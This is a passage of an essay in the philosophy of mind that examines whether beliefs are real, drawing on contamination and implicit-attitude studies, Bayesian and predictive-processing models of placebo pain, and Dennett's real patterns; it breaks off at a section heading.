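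Jenson calls the opposite of robustness "fragility". A thing is fragile if independent and apparently reliable methods give very different results and nobody can adequately explain the difference. Phlogiston was fragile in this sense. Wood leaves ash that weighs less than the wood did, as if something had escaped, but metals get heavier when they burn. Jenson also cites Richard Shweder's work on personality. Psychologists could predict a person's score for "autonomy" on a test better from her score for a different trait on that test than from her autonomy in an interview. Similarly, the child who was more assertive at the breakfast table was not the more assertive one in the playroom.

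To apply this to belief, Jenson needs at least two ways of detecting it, which he takes from the belief role. People tend to say what they believe when they are sincere, and to act on it when they want something. So one can ask people what they believe or watch what they do.

### Stockings, fudge and sweaters

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, and generally explained their choice by a quality such as colour or texture. Jenson thinks they said the stockings differed but behaved as if they believed them to be the same. This seems wrong, because someone who thinks the right-hand pair is softer will also choose it. The experiment instead shows that people can be mistaken about why they did something.

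His main behavioural evidence comes from research on contamination. In 1986 Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff reported in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* that people rejected fudge shaped like dog faeces and threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked. They found such effects in all 50 participants. In another experiment, participants watched a researcher pour sugar from a shop packet into two clean bottles. The participants then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison", and labelled them. Most were more reluctant to drink from the one they had labelled cyanide.

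Jenson suggests that, at some level, people who refuse the fudge believe that it is faeces, and people who refuse to wear Adolf Hitler's laundered sweater believe that it carries his evil. But someone who believed that a bottle contained cyanide would do more than hesitate. She would warn the next participant and be alarmed to see the researcher take a sip. Apart from their reluctance, people in these experiments presumably behave consistently with what they say.

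*The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* reports that people also show some reluctance even when the label says "not sodium cyanide" or "not poison". Adding "not" reverses the label's meaning, so a belief based on reading it should reverse too, but an association between the word "poison" and danger could remain because the word is still there. In *Do people ever engage in “magical thinking”?*, Pascal Boyer similarly proposes that a label such as "vomit" on a glass automatically sets off a system for detecting threats, without the person needing any magical belief about the contents.

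Association alone doesn't explain everything, however. Fedotova and Rozin (2018), in *Contamination, association, or social communication*, asked 131 people whether they would rather hold an English dictionary that Hitler had owned and used or a new copy of *Mein Kampf*. Of the 62 who preferred *Mein Kampf*, 39 also said that it was the stronger reminder of Hitler. In another experiment, students imagined handling, in private, a T-shirt that Hitler had worn. They preferred to wear gloves, and the preference was no weaker when they imagined ripping the shirt up, which should have made their disapproval clear. They seem to have felt that something had rubbed off on the shirt. This gives Jenson's view a little support, although a system for avoiding infection could treat contact the same way without the person believing anything about evil.

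A larger difficulty is that the contamination studies don't show much conflict between speech and behaviour. *Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) describes participants who laughed at themselves or almost apologised, but freely admitted to the aversion. The conflict the researchers did find was between answers to different questions. They asked people to imagine wearing a sweater alone in their room for three hours. The sweater had been new when a convicted murderer wore it for a day, and it had since been washed thoroughly. Some people rated how unpleasant this would be, some chose between this sweater and one that the murderer hadn't worn, and others said what they would pay to avoid wearing it. The table gives the percentage in each group who showed no aversion.

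| Group | Rating | Choice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, January 1994 | 18% | – | 52% |
| Students, March 1994 | 23% | 11% | 57% |
| People called for jury service, 2002 | 17% | 13% | 66% |

Rozin and colleagues think that people are more rational when money is involved. It is also possible that many people find the sweater slightly unpleasant, but not enough to pay a dollar to avoid it. In that case the ratings and prices are both accurate but measure different things. The answers were all about imaginary sweaters, so they don't show what people would do with a real one.

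### Implicit attitudes

Jenson's other body of evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test. According to *Implicit association tests for all*, the test's inventors wanted to measure influences on behaviour that people might be unable to discover by introspection. In the version about race, people first say anonymously whether they prefer European Americans, prefer African Americans or like both equally. They then sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two buttons. In one round, European American faces share a button with good words such as "joy" and "love", and African American faces share the other with bad words such as "evil" and "hurt". In the next round, the pairings are reversed. Most people are slower in that round, including many who say they have no preference.

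Jenson quotes a 2007 review of data collected online, in which the average preference for white people was 0.80 standard deviations on the implicit tests and 0.31 in what people said. He is wrong to call this the widest possible variance between measures, because both averages lean the same way and differ only in size. Perrin would have been unhappy with such a gap, but the two results don't go in opposite directions, as they do when burning makes wood lighter and metal heavier.

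It is also unclear which belief the test is supposed to detect. Jenson accepts that it may measure a preference, but replies that racist preferences usually rest on beliefs, for example about intelligence or crime. However, someone might link African American faces with "hurt" because she believes that African Americans have suffered great injustice.

Later research has cast more doubt on the test as a measure of individuals. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses*, analysed six datasets from 2,036 people who took the race test on two occasions. They used statistical models to separate people's associations from other influences on their responses, such as the effort to be accurate. The estimates of accuracy-related processes were fairly stable but the estimates of associations were not, so either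 the associations change with the situation or the test measures them badly.

The test also predicts little. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared scores with 250 outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.079. Squaring this gives 0.006, so differences in test scores account for well under 1% of the differences in a typical outcome. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, concluded that the test adds almost nothing to predictions based on what people say about themselves. But in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, two tests, one about race and one about hair, slightly improved predictions beyond self-report. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an outcome about 0.12 standard deviations higher.

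Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no evidence that these tests measure hidden attitudes. If the tests only measure what questionnaires measure, with more random error, a person could get different results on the two without having two conflicting states.

A noisy test can still get a group's average right, so none of this shows that the average preference is an illusion. But Jenson wants to say that particular people believe one thing according to their words and the opposite according to their reaction times, and for that, individual scores must reflect something fairly stable about each person. His definition of fragility also applies only to measures that seem reliable, and this test no longer seems reliable.

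### Ways of saving belief

Jenson expected people to defend belief against his evidence, and he answers several of their likely replies.

Gendler would say that people believe what they avow and that a second kind of state, an alief, produces the automatic response. Jenson agrees that there are two kinds of state, but sees no reason to call only the conscious one "belief". Gendler distinguishes them partly by how they respond to evidence, but Jenson thinks there are exceptions on both sides. The people who received invented scores for judging suicide notes, for example, kept a conscious belief after learning that it had no basis, and training in specific habits of thought can weaken automatic stereotypes. Jenson also says that when the two states conflict, the alief determines what people do, although that was supposed to be the role of belief.

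The training example is weak, because practising a new habit can change a response without providing evidence that the response was mistaken. Jenson admits that he uses "evidence" loosely here. The claim about action is also too general, since visitors step onto the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon because of their beliefs, not their aliefs.

**Contradictory beliefs.** When measures of belief conflict, people may hold both beliefs. Jenson objects that we normally assume other people are rational and attribute a contradiction to them only as a last resort. He imagines Sarah, a social scientist and civil rights activist who works in university admissions and rejects a disproportionate number of applicants with names like DeShawn or LaTonya. He thinks it adds confusion to say that she believes African Americans are intellectually equal and also believes they are inferior. He prefers to say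 that she has an "automatic representation" and a "control representation", and that the automatic one is more likely to guide her behaviour when she is tired at the end of the day.

This is a better explanation because it predicts when Sarah will discriminate. But the prediction doesn't depend on the new names for the states, since a psychologist who thinks that beliefs come in separate fragments could make the same prediction by saying that tiredness affects which fragment is active.

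**In-between belief.** The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that someone like Sarah neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe that the races are equal. Jenson objects that this does not explain why she behaves as she does or how she might change. That is true, but a description can be accurate without explaining her behaviour. It may be correct to call a man "fairly honest" even though we can't predict from this when he will lie.

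A realist could treat the two states as two types of belief. Jenson replies that the general category of belief would then have to be scientifically useful in its own right. Biologists recognise flowering plants and conifers as groups, but no evolutionary group contains all trees and only trees, and Jenson sees no scientific reason to invent a category for them. Following Machery, he asks what generalisations are true of all beliefs, beyond those that define them, and he can't think of any.

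This is his strongest answer, but the dissonance experiments offer at least one candidate for such a generalisation. The category of trees is also useful to an ecologist who studies how shade affects a forest floor.

**Self-deception.** Someone who says "I like both groups equally" may have a false belief about what she likes, while the test detects her real attitude. Jenson notes that her two beliefs would then not contradict each other, since one is about other people and the other is about herself. But he argues that self-deception can't be the usual explanation, because people's test scores also differ from what they report about Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and few of them care enough about soft drinks to deceive themselves.

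But people can be mistaken about their own preferences without having a motive to be. Someone may think that she likes both drinks equally, yet reach for one more often. Her report then reflects what she believes about her preference, while her behaviour reflects the preference itself. Jenson adds that people who hear "I like both groups equally" will also infer that the speaker believes the groups *are* equal. They may well, but this is a further inference, and the questionnaire had no question about that belief.

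### Moore's reply

Moore rejects the inference from robustness to fragility, arguing that disagreement between methods can lower our confidence that something exists but is a much weaker reason to deny it than agreement is to accept it. If thirteen methods agree, the agreement is hard to explain unless they are detecting something. Disagreement between two methods is easy to explain, since the thing may not exist or at least one of the methods may be faulty.

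Moore also points out that the belief role specifies only what beliefs *typically* do. A state that guides behaviour but doesn't lead to sincere assertion could therefore be an unusual belief, and experiments designed to produce odd behaviour are likely to turn up such states. A category can be useful even when its members differ in many ways, as physicists find when they class liquid nitrogen, mercury and coffee as liquids.

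There has to be some limit to this, because if a state could count as a belief without affecting what people say or do, no experiment could count against the existence of beliefs. Moore's reply works as long as the unusual cases still play most of a belief's usual role, and it is doubtful that the response to a "poison" label does.

Moore gives a better example of disagreement than Jenson's. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner showed children a puppet whose cheese was moved while the puppet was away. They asked where the puppet would look for the cheese and recorded where the children looked. Among children older than two years and eleven months, 90% looked where the puppet had left the cheese, but only 45% gave that place as their answer. The two measures concern the same question at the same moment, and neither seems to reflect disgust or preference.

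Moore thinks the serious threat to the concept of belief is that it might become redundant, and he compares it to the concept of an innate trait. People expect an innate trait to develop in any environment and to occur in every normal member of the species, but a trait can have one of these features without the other. All the birds of a species may learn the same song from their elders, and a genetic disease can be unavoidable for those who inherit it but still be rare. A scientist who calls a trait "innate" because it has one feature may wrongly infer the other. "Belief" would cause the same trouble if psychologists regularly inferred what people will do from what they say and were regularly wrong. Moore thinks the evidence doesn't show this yet.

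### Delusions and religious credence

Delusions and religious convictions give further reason to doubt that belief is a single kind. People with Capgras delusion hardly act on what they insist is true, and overwhelming evidence doesn't change their minds. Van Leeuwen argues that religious credence also differs in kind from factual belief. In his view, factual beliefs respond to evidence and guide people everywhere, whereas religious credences guide them mainly in religious settings.

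Grace Helton and Carolina Flores suggest how a state could be a belief even if the person doesn't revise it in response to evidence. A china pot wrapped in Styrofoam is still fragile, but the wrapping masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when dropped. Similarly, a person may have the ability to revise a belief in response to evidence while something stops her from using it. Strong bodily sensations might do this in a delusion, and the wish to think well of oneself might do it in ordinary life.

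In *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, Ganapini raises two problems for this reply. First, some conditions damage the ability to respond to evidence. Bob is so depressed that he can't see how much other people love him, and he can't respond to the evidence while the depression lasts. It would be strange to conclude that he doesn't really believe he is unloved. Second, imagining can pass the same test. A child who pretends that a banana is a phone stops when the game ends, so she too could respond to the facts all along. If a worshipper thinks that the gods are watching her during a ceremony and drops the idea afterwards, the ceremony may have masked the evidence against a belief, or it may have encouraged her to imagine something, and the appeal to masking doesn't settle which.

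The reply would be more useful if it led to predictions. If strange sensations mask the evidence against a delusion, the delusion should weaken when the sensations stop. If loyalty to a group masks the evidence against a religious or political claim, people should become more responsive to evidence when they have less to lose by leaving the group.

Ganapini proposes a different test, based on dissonance. A state counts as a belief if a person who notices that it conflicts with her other beliefs feels uncomfortable and tries to remove the conflict, even irrationally. When others told a woman with Capgras delusion that the "impostor" looked very much like her son, she replied that the impostor had eyes of a different colour and wasn't as big. Another patient, who thought she was dead, avoided evidence that she was alive because it "pointed to my insanity". On this test, both delusions are beliefs.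 A director working on two films can imagine incompatible things on the two sets without discomfort, so those imaginings are not beliefs.

The test may divide religious people. Someone who affirms a doctrine at church and cheerfully denies it at work doesn't believe it, but someone troubled by the conflict probably does. The test also suggests that the aversion to faeces-shaped fudge isn't a belief, because people laugh at their aversion but don't invent reasons to think the fudge is dangerous.

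The test can't detect a belief if the person never notices anything that conflicts with it, and embarrassment at looking inconsistent may be hard to distinguish from the discomfort Ganapini has in mind. But it gives psychologists a measure besides speech and ordinary action, and in some cases its results match what people say when their everyday behaviour doesn't.

### Elimination, kind dissolution or better measurement?

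Jenson's argument provides little support for eliminativism. He says that sufficiently fragile things do not exist, but he replaces belief with two kinds of inner representation that have content and cause behaviour. Those are Fodor's two conditions for realism, so Jenson has divided belief rather than eliminated it.

If Jenson is right about the evidence, it supports kind dissolution. But Perrin's argument was so good because every method estimated the same number, and Jenson's measures mostly don't meet that standard. He compares a report of liking with a reaction time, and a statement about fudge with a feeling of disgust. He also picks cases that researchers studied because they were surprising, and no journal will publish the ordinary cases in which measures agree. For example, if someone asks Sydney where the beer is, watches where she goes to get it, and offers her a bet on where it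 is, the three results will normally agree.

A fair test would take one proposition at a time and measure what people say about it, what they infer from it, and how they choose and bet. It would also have to allow for noise, because even two measures of exactly the same state can't be expected to correlate above the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the ceiling is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, so a correlation of 0.6 would be close to perfect agreement.

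Such research could still show that "belief" covers more than one kind of state. The gap between where children look and what they say is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Quick responses, such as glances and reaction times, might agree with one another across many topics, and so might statements, plans and bets, while the two groups of measures often disagreed. Psychologists would then have a good reason to study two states under separate names. They need better measures to find out whether this is the case.

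## Are the "beliefs" in Bayesian models of the brain the beliefs of everyday life?

According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis in computational neuroscience, the brain stores beliefs about the body and the world and revises them as the senses supply new evidence. In this field, a "belief" is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each of several possible states of the world. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that researchers in the area use "belief" and "probability distribution" interchangeably. If the hypothesis is true and these distributions are also beliefs in the everyday sense, then realists are right that beliefs are real states that explain behaviour.

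A probability distribution in a Bayesian model resembles a set of credences, one for each possibility. But a credence is a person's degree of belief, and the model may attribute the distribution to a part of the visual system that the person doesn't know exists.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing probabilities in response to evidence. Suppose Sydney thinks it 75% likely that there is beer in the fridge. Then her flatmate shuts the fridge door and she hears a clink. She thinks a clink has a probability of 0.8 if there is beer inside, and 0.4 if there is only food. The 75% is her prior, and the probabilities of a clink in each case are the likelihoods. Multiplying the prior probability of each case by its likelihood gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 for beer and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for only food. The posterior, her new probability that there is beer, is 0.6 / (0.6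 + 0.1), or about 86%.

The same rule works for quantities such as pain. If the prior and the likelihood are both bell-shaped curves, the posterior is centred on their weighted average. The weights are their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance:

felt pain = (expected pain × its precision + signal × its precision) / (sum of the precisions)

Suppose a patient expects a pain of 3 out of 10, with a variance of 1, and the signal from her nerves indicates 7, with a variance of 3. The precisions are 1 and 1/3, so she feels (3 × 1 + 7 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 4. If we swap the variances, she feels (3 × 1/3 + 7 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 6. The expected pain and the signal are the same in both cases, but the placebo effect is 3 points in the first and 1 in the second. The formula also covers nocebo effects. If she expects a pain of 9 with a variance of 1, the original signal of 7 with a variance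 of 3 feels like 8.5.

### Predictive processing

Predictive processing extends this idea to the whole brain. As Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, explains, the brain doesn't build up a picture of the world from raw sensations. It starts with a model that predicts what the senses will deliver. Each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives an error signal when the prediction is wrong. (This is an error about any kind of input, whereas the smokers' reward prediction errors concerned only gains and losses.)

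The brain can reduce the error by revising its prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true. Many researchers call the second way "active inference", although others use the name for the whole theory.

The review *Placebo and nocebo effects on pain* (Zamfira, Fassina and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to placebos. Words, past treatments and the sight of other people getting better can change the brain's prediction about pain or how precise that prediction is. A precise prediction of relief makes the brain give less weight to the signal from the nerves, and a precise prediction of harm can make the same signal hurt more. This would explain why painkillers work much better when patients know they are getting them. It also fits Pollo's finding that surgical patients asked for less of the real drug when they were surer that the drip was a painkiller.

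### How well does the model fit?

Few studies have formally tested the Bayesian model of placebo pain relief, according to Courtin and Fardo (2025). Grahl, Onat and Büchel (2018) did so in *The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia*. They told 62 healthy young men that mild electrical stimulation relieves pain, but kept the stimulator switched off. During training, they secretly turned down the heat on each man's arm whenever the "treatment" was supposedly on. For half the men, the reduced heat was always the same, and for the other half it varied around the same average. In the test that followed, the heat was identical with and without the treatment.

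The researchers estimated each man's prior from how he had rated the treated heat in training, and the likelihood from how he rated untreated heat. They used both to predict the size of his placebo effect. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.44, so they accounted for about 19% of the differences between the men. The researchers also compared the Bayesian model with one in which training made no difference, and put the overall probability of the Bayesian model at 0.913. But individually, the data favoured the Bayesian model in 31 men, the rival in seven, and neither clearly in the other 24.

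The rival model assumed that people don't learn from training, so any model in which they do would probably have done better. The findings about precision are more informative. Men whose ratings had varied less during training tended to have larger placebo effects, but the average of those ratings did not predict the size of the effect. The group with constant heat also had a larger placebo effect than the group with varying heat (7.0 points against 1.2 on a 100-point scale). However, this comparison leaves out 13 men in whom the training had not produced the intended difference, so it is no longer fully randomised.

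Even if the model fits, the prior in this experiment may not be a belief. Grahl and colleagues inferred it from ratings of past pain, and both groups had been told the same thing about the treatment. They also found that activity in the periaqueductal grey varied with the precision of the prior relative to the signal. This area of the brainstem helps control pain, and few people would expect it to hold a person's opinions about electrical stimulation.

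In *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia*, Camerone, Tosi and Romano (2025) came closer to measuring belief. They told 60 volunteers that an inactive device would reduce pain, increase it or do nothing. Before each electric shock, the volunteers said how much pain they expected and how confident they were. Compared with the control group, pain fell by about 0.7 points out of 10 in the placebo group and rose by about 0.6 in the nocebo group.

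The results for confidence were mixed. Expected pain predicted felt pain more strongly in more confident people, as the theory implies, but the data were 9.39 times more likely under a model without this interaction between confidence and expectation. Confident volunteers also felt pain closer to what they had expected, which Camerone and colleagues count as strong support. But the shocks never changed in strength, so people who had learned how the shocks felt would have been both confident and accurate, even if their confidence had no effect on the pain.

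The simplest version of the model also does not easily explain why placebo effects last. If each posterior becomes the next prior, the patient who felt a pain of 4 now expects 4, with a variance of 0.75. Another signal of 7 would then feel like 4.6, and after enough repetitions the relief would disappear. But the effects in this experiment stayed stable over three sessions, and Montgomery and Kirsch found that theirs grew. This may be because the brain treats the relief it has produced as fresh evidence that the treatment works.

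The formula also gives the prior the same weight however far it is from the signal. In two sets of data on pain cues, people's beliefs had less influence the further they were from the signal. According to *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception*, the best explanation was a more elaborate Bayesian model in which people keep updating what each cue leads them to expect.

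These repairs may be correct, but a framework that can accommodate so many results gets less support from any one of them. *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* argues that the success of Bayesian models doesn't justify concluding that minds really work this way, since the approach is no simpler or more unifying than its alternatives. If the brain fits a Bayesian model only in the way a falling stone fits an equation, the probability distributions exist in the scientists' model and not in the brain, so they are not evidence for or against beliefs.

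### Edges, light and cats

Dewhurst argues that even if the brain does contain such distributions, they are very different from the beliefs of folk psychology. We ordinarily say that someone believes it is raining or that she doesn't, while a predictive brain gives rain a probability. Lower-level predictions are about details such as edges and gradients of light. Higher-level predictions combine several senses with emotions and the state of the body, in ways that everyday language may have no words for.

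The point about probability is not a very serious problem for realists, who can say that people have credences too. The point about content shows that most predictions in the brain are not beliefs, but realists don't have to claim that they are. Fodor didn't think every process in the visual system was a belief either.

Some higher-level predictions look more like everyday beliefs. Jakob Hohwy, a leading defender of predictive processing, gives the example of a cat walking behind something that partly hides it. Parts of the cat appear and disappear, and the brain can predict these changes by predicting a whole cat that persists behind the obstacle. It is natural to describe this as believing that a cat is there. Dewhurst accepts the resemblance but points out that the prediction would still be probabilistic and nothing like a sentence.

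That is more a problem for Fodor's theory of belief than for belief itself. But defenders of predictive processing still need to explain how a system that evolved to anticipate sensations can rearrange the parts of a thought, as an inner language can in the example of the tiger and the mouse.

### Is there room for desire?

A more radical challenge to folk psychology concerns desire. Everyday explanations of behaviour need a desire as well as a belief. Some leading defenders of predictive processing, including Karl Friston and Andy Clark, think predictions can serve as both. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later and therefore expects itself to press. Clark calls the result a "desert landscape", in which expectations replace goals and rewards.

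Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, think the single-state theory is mistaken. Suppose my hand is by my side and I want to put it on a mug. According to the theory, my brain predicts that my hand is already on the mug, and my muscles make the prediction true. My brain has to give less weight to sensory evidence of where my hand is, or that evidence would correct the prediction before my hand moved. But people can watch their hand as they reach and adjust its path if it is knocked off course. They seem to need one state for where the hand is and another for where it should go.

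Addiction also suggests that "belief-like" and "desire-like" states are distinct, since someone can feel a strong urge to take a drug while expecting no pleasure from it. Yon and colleagues therefore want cognitive science to keep the two separate. They don't claim that these are the beliefs and desires people talk about, because their belief-like states include patterns of activity in the sensory systems that nobody is aware of.

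Another well-known difficulty for the single-state theory is the dark room problem. If the brain only minimises prediction errors, people should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them. The usual reply is that people are born with optimistic predictions that resist revision, for instance that they will have full stomachs. As a person in the dark room gets hungry, this prediction becomes increasingly wrong, and she has to go out and eat to make it true.

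But according to Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, such predictions must persist despite some evidence and change in response to other evidence. Someone who goes thirsty for a while must not conclude that she is a person who doesn't drink when thirsty. Yet if she learns that the water is contaminated, she must stop predicting that she will drink it. Colin Klein, who raised this objection, thinks the case is much easier to explain if she has a separate desire that can change while her other beliefs stay the same.

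Junker and colleagues point out that a later version of the theory, introduced by Friston and others in 2015, works differently. The system considers several courses of action and scores each by its expected free energy. An action gets a better (lower) score if it is likely to bring about preferred outcomes or reduce uncertainty. The system stores what it has learned about the world separately from its preferred outcomes. An agent that prefers to see red can explore an entirely blue world, learn that it will only ever see blue, and still prefer red. It would be very hard to describe this agent's behaviour without something like both belief and desire.

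Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, also think the conflict is superficial. The equations contain terms for what an agent wants and how strongly, although none is called "desire". Smith and colleagues illustrate this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. They think the models can even improve on everyday explanation by separating the drive to find things out from the drive to get a reward.

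Sydney's case fits this version well. Learning that the beer is gone would change her model of the world, while giving up drinking would change her preferred outcomes. Folk psychology distinguishes the two cases in the same way.

This shows that active inference and folk psychology are compatible, but not that folk psychology is true. The simulated agents have separate preferences because their designers gave them some, and brains may not be organised this way. The change also makes the theory less simple, since it can no longer explain everything with one kind of state. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still thinks the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and treats desire as a kind of inference that starts from how a person feels.

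The argument over desire also shows that the technical vocabulary can mislead. Researchers often call an agent's preferred outcomes "prior beliefs" because they too are probability distributions. But these distributions guide action and don't change just because the world doesn't match them, so in everyday terms they are desires. We have to look at what a Bayesian "belief" does to tell whether it is a belief in the everyday sense.

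### Knowing better and still seeing it

Suppose a patient says, "This cream eases pain", and a model attributes to her brain a prior that predicts low pain when the cream is on. To show that the prior is her belief, or at least part of it, we would need to find that the two have roughly the same content. They should also change together, so that evidence which convinces her that the cream is useless also makes the prior predict more pain. The prior should also help to explain what else she does, such as recommending the cream to a friend. A stated belief might correspond to many predictions at several levels rather than to a single state in one place.

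In *Hacking the Predictive Mind* (2024), Clark describes how one of his terminally ill mother's pills changed from pink to blue, with no significant difference in the ingredients. She insisted that the pink ones had made her feel much better. Clark tried to convince her that the blue ones were just as good, hoping that her believing this would make it true. His plan made sense only if changing what she believed could also change what her brain predicted.

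Visual illusions are a good test because the two kinds of belief differ there. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but one looks longer because the fins at its ends point outwards instead of inwards. Someone who measures the lines will say they are equal, bet on it, and cut two pieces of string to the same length if asked to match them, even though one line still looks longer to her.

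If her knowledge is just another prior, the pain formula implies that the illusion should almost vanish. Suppose that one line looks 10% longer, with a variance of 1, and that after using the ruler she is convinced that the difference is 0, with a variance of 0.01. The precisions are then 1 and 100, and combining the two estimates gives a visible difference of (10 × 1 + 0 × 100) / 101, or about 0.1%. Since the illusion persists, her knowledge either doesn't enter the calculation or has very little weight in it, even though she is certain. So a person's confidence is not always the same as the precision in the model. Zamfira and colleagues also distinguish the two, and report that researchers still debate what part confidence plays.

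Whatever prior produces the illusion is not a belief about these two lines, because it doesn't respond to evidence that the viewer accepts and doesn't guide her when she cuts the string. But she does believe that the lines are equal, and a complete theory of her brain must explain why she says so and acts on it. The illusion is therefore a reason not to call every Bayesian prior a belief, but it doesn't help eliminativists show that there are no beliefs.

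Pain seems to depend more on what people believe than the Müller-Lyer illusion does. In Benedetti's experiments, what volunteers heard about an injection changed its effect on pain but not its effect on growth hormone, which is more like the illusion. Grahl's experiment could be extended to test this directly. If researchers told the men after training that the stimulator had been off all along, and the relief stopped at once, the prior would look like a belief that the treatment works. If the relief continued, it would look more like whatever makes the line seem longer. (The researchers would also have to check that the men believed them.)

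According to Clark, open-label placebos show that many of the predictions behind placebo effects are not beliefs in the ordinary sense. These placebos are weaker evidence than the illusion, because it is still unclear whether they work through belief.

Dewhurst would prefer neuroscientists to find a new word for these predictions, as they did when they adopted "surprisal" for a technical notion of surprise. The illusion is a good reason to take this advice. But Dewhurst doesn't want to eliminate folk psychology, and thinks the beliefs it describes are real. On this view, talk about beliefs describes broad patterns in what someone does, and it was a mistake to look for beliefs inside the head.

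## Can beliefs be real without being inner causes?

Dewhurst's suggestion that beliefs are broad patterns in what people do belongs to a family of views between strong realism and eliminativism. Defenders of these views think it is right to say that people have beliefs, but don't expect anyone to find a belief inside the brain. They therefore have to explain experiments in which beliefs seem to have effects. In the craving experiment by Gu and colleagues, a nicotine cigarette reliably reduced smokers' craving only when the researchers had said it contained nicotine. It is natural to say that a smoker craved less because she believed she was getting nicotine, but it is not obvious what makes that explanation true if her belief isn't an inner state that reduced her craving.

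### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with examples. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics, for instance to work out a diver's path to the water. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that things will work as they should, and so predicts that a jogger's pulse will rise as she runs uphill. Someone who takes the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to something and predicts that it will act rationally, given them.

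Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food. As physical movements, these have little in common. But they form a pattern if we assume she believes a hurricane may be coming, and we can then guess what else she will do. In Dennett's view, having the belief is nothing more than fitting such a pattern.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction by comparing them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a part of an object, but physicists need it to describe how real forces act. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use. He tries to show that beliefs are like the centre of gravity by giving a general account of when a pattern is real.

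### Bars, gliders and chess

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if the data can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list every element, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He starts with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, beginning with black, which produces five black bars. A computer then changes some of the dots at random. A "bit map", which gives the colour of every dot in turn, takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can describe the bars and list the exceptions instead. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90. The more dots are wrong, the smaller the saving, and there is none if the noise has wiped out the bars completely.

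People can often make useful predictions without accounting for the exceptions. A gambler who bets on the colour of the next dot can do well by assuming that there are bars and allowing for some errors. Another gambler might find a more complicated pattern that predicts part of what the first treats as noise. The second gambler will lose fewer bets but spend longer on each calculation, so she won't necessarily make more money. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that which one to use depends on whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra calculation.

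His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. Under this rule, a certain group of five cells, called a glider, travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell ever moves. In principle, one could use such shapes to build a computer that plays chess. Someone who wanted to predict what this enormous grid would do next could apply the rule to trillions of cells, over and over, or she could work out the best chess move in her head. The second method would sometimes give the wrong answer, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it, but it would save a vast amount of work. Similarly, anyone can predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at him, but not by tracing the light to his eyes and the signals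 through his nerves.

Fodor thought that everyday predictions succeed because they pick up a pattern of sentences in the brain, despite some noise. Dennett illustrates another possibility with a pattern of black bars. He starts with black dots clustered loosely around five positions, then repeatedly picks three neighbouring dots and gives all three the majority colour. This produces bars with fairly sharp edges, although he never specified any edges. Dennett suspects that language sharpens beliefs in much the same way, because people have to put a complicated state of mind into separate words. The example shows that successful belief-desire prediction is weak evidence for inner sentences in particular, though it doesn't show that brains work like this.

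Dennett accepts that two people might interpret Ella's behaviour differently, and that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Many realists find this hard to believe. The two interpreters might be right about equally often for years and still disagree about what she will do on some crucial occasion. Davidson compares such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison makes the disagreement look too harmless, since the two interpreters would place different bets on what she will do.

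On this account, the smoker believes that her cigarette contains nicotine if treating her as believing it is a good way to predict her behaviour. Dennett thinks such a belief can still have causal power. He points out that a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and that changing its colour matters less than changing its meaning. He says that anyone who finds a pattern like this has found a causal power. This is close to Woodward's test for causes, and her belief seems to pass it, because her craving changed when the researchers changed what they told her.

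So Dennett can say that a belief is a cause without being a separate item in the head. But the sign doesn't favour him over Fodor, who would also expect its meaning to matter. Also, if craving less is part of the pattern that makes up the smoker's belief, the belief can't have caused her to crave less. Dennett would have to say that the belief consists of the rest of the pattern, such as what she would say about the cigarette, and then explain why that should affect her craving.

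### Belief as a character trait

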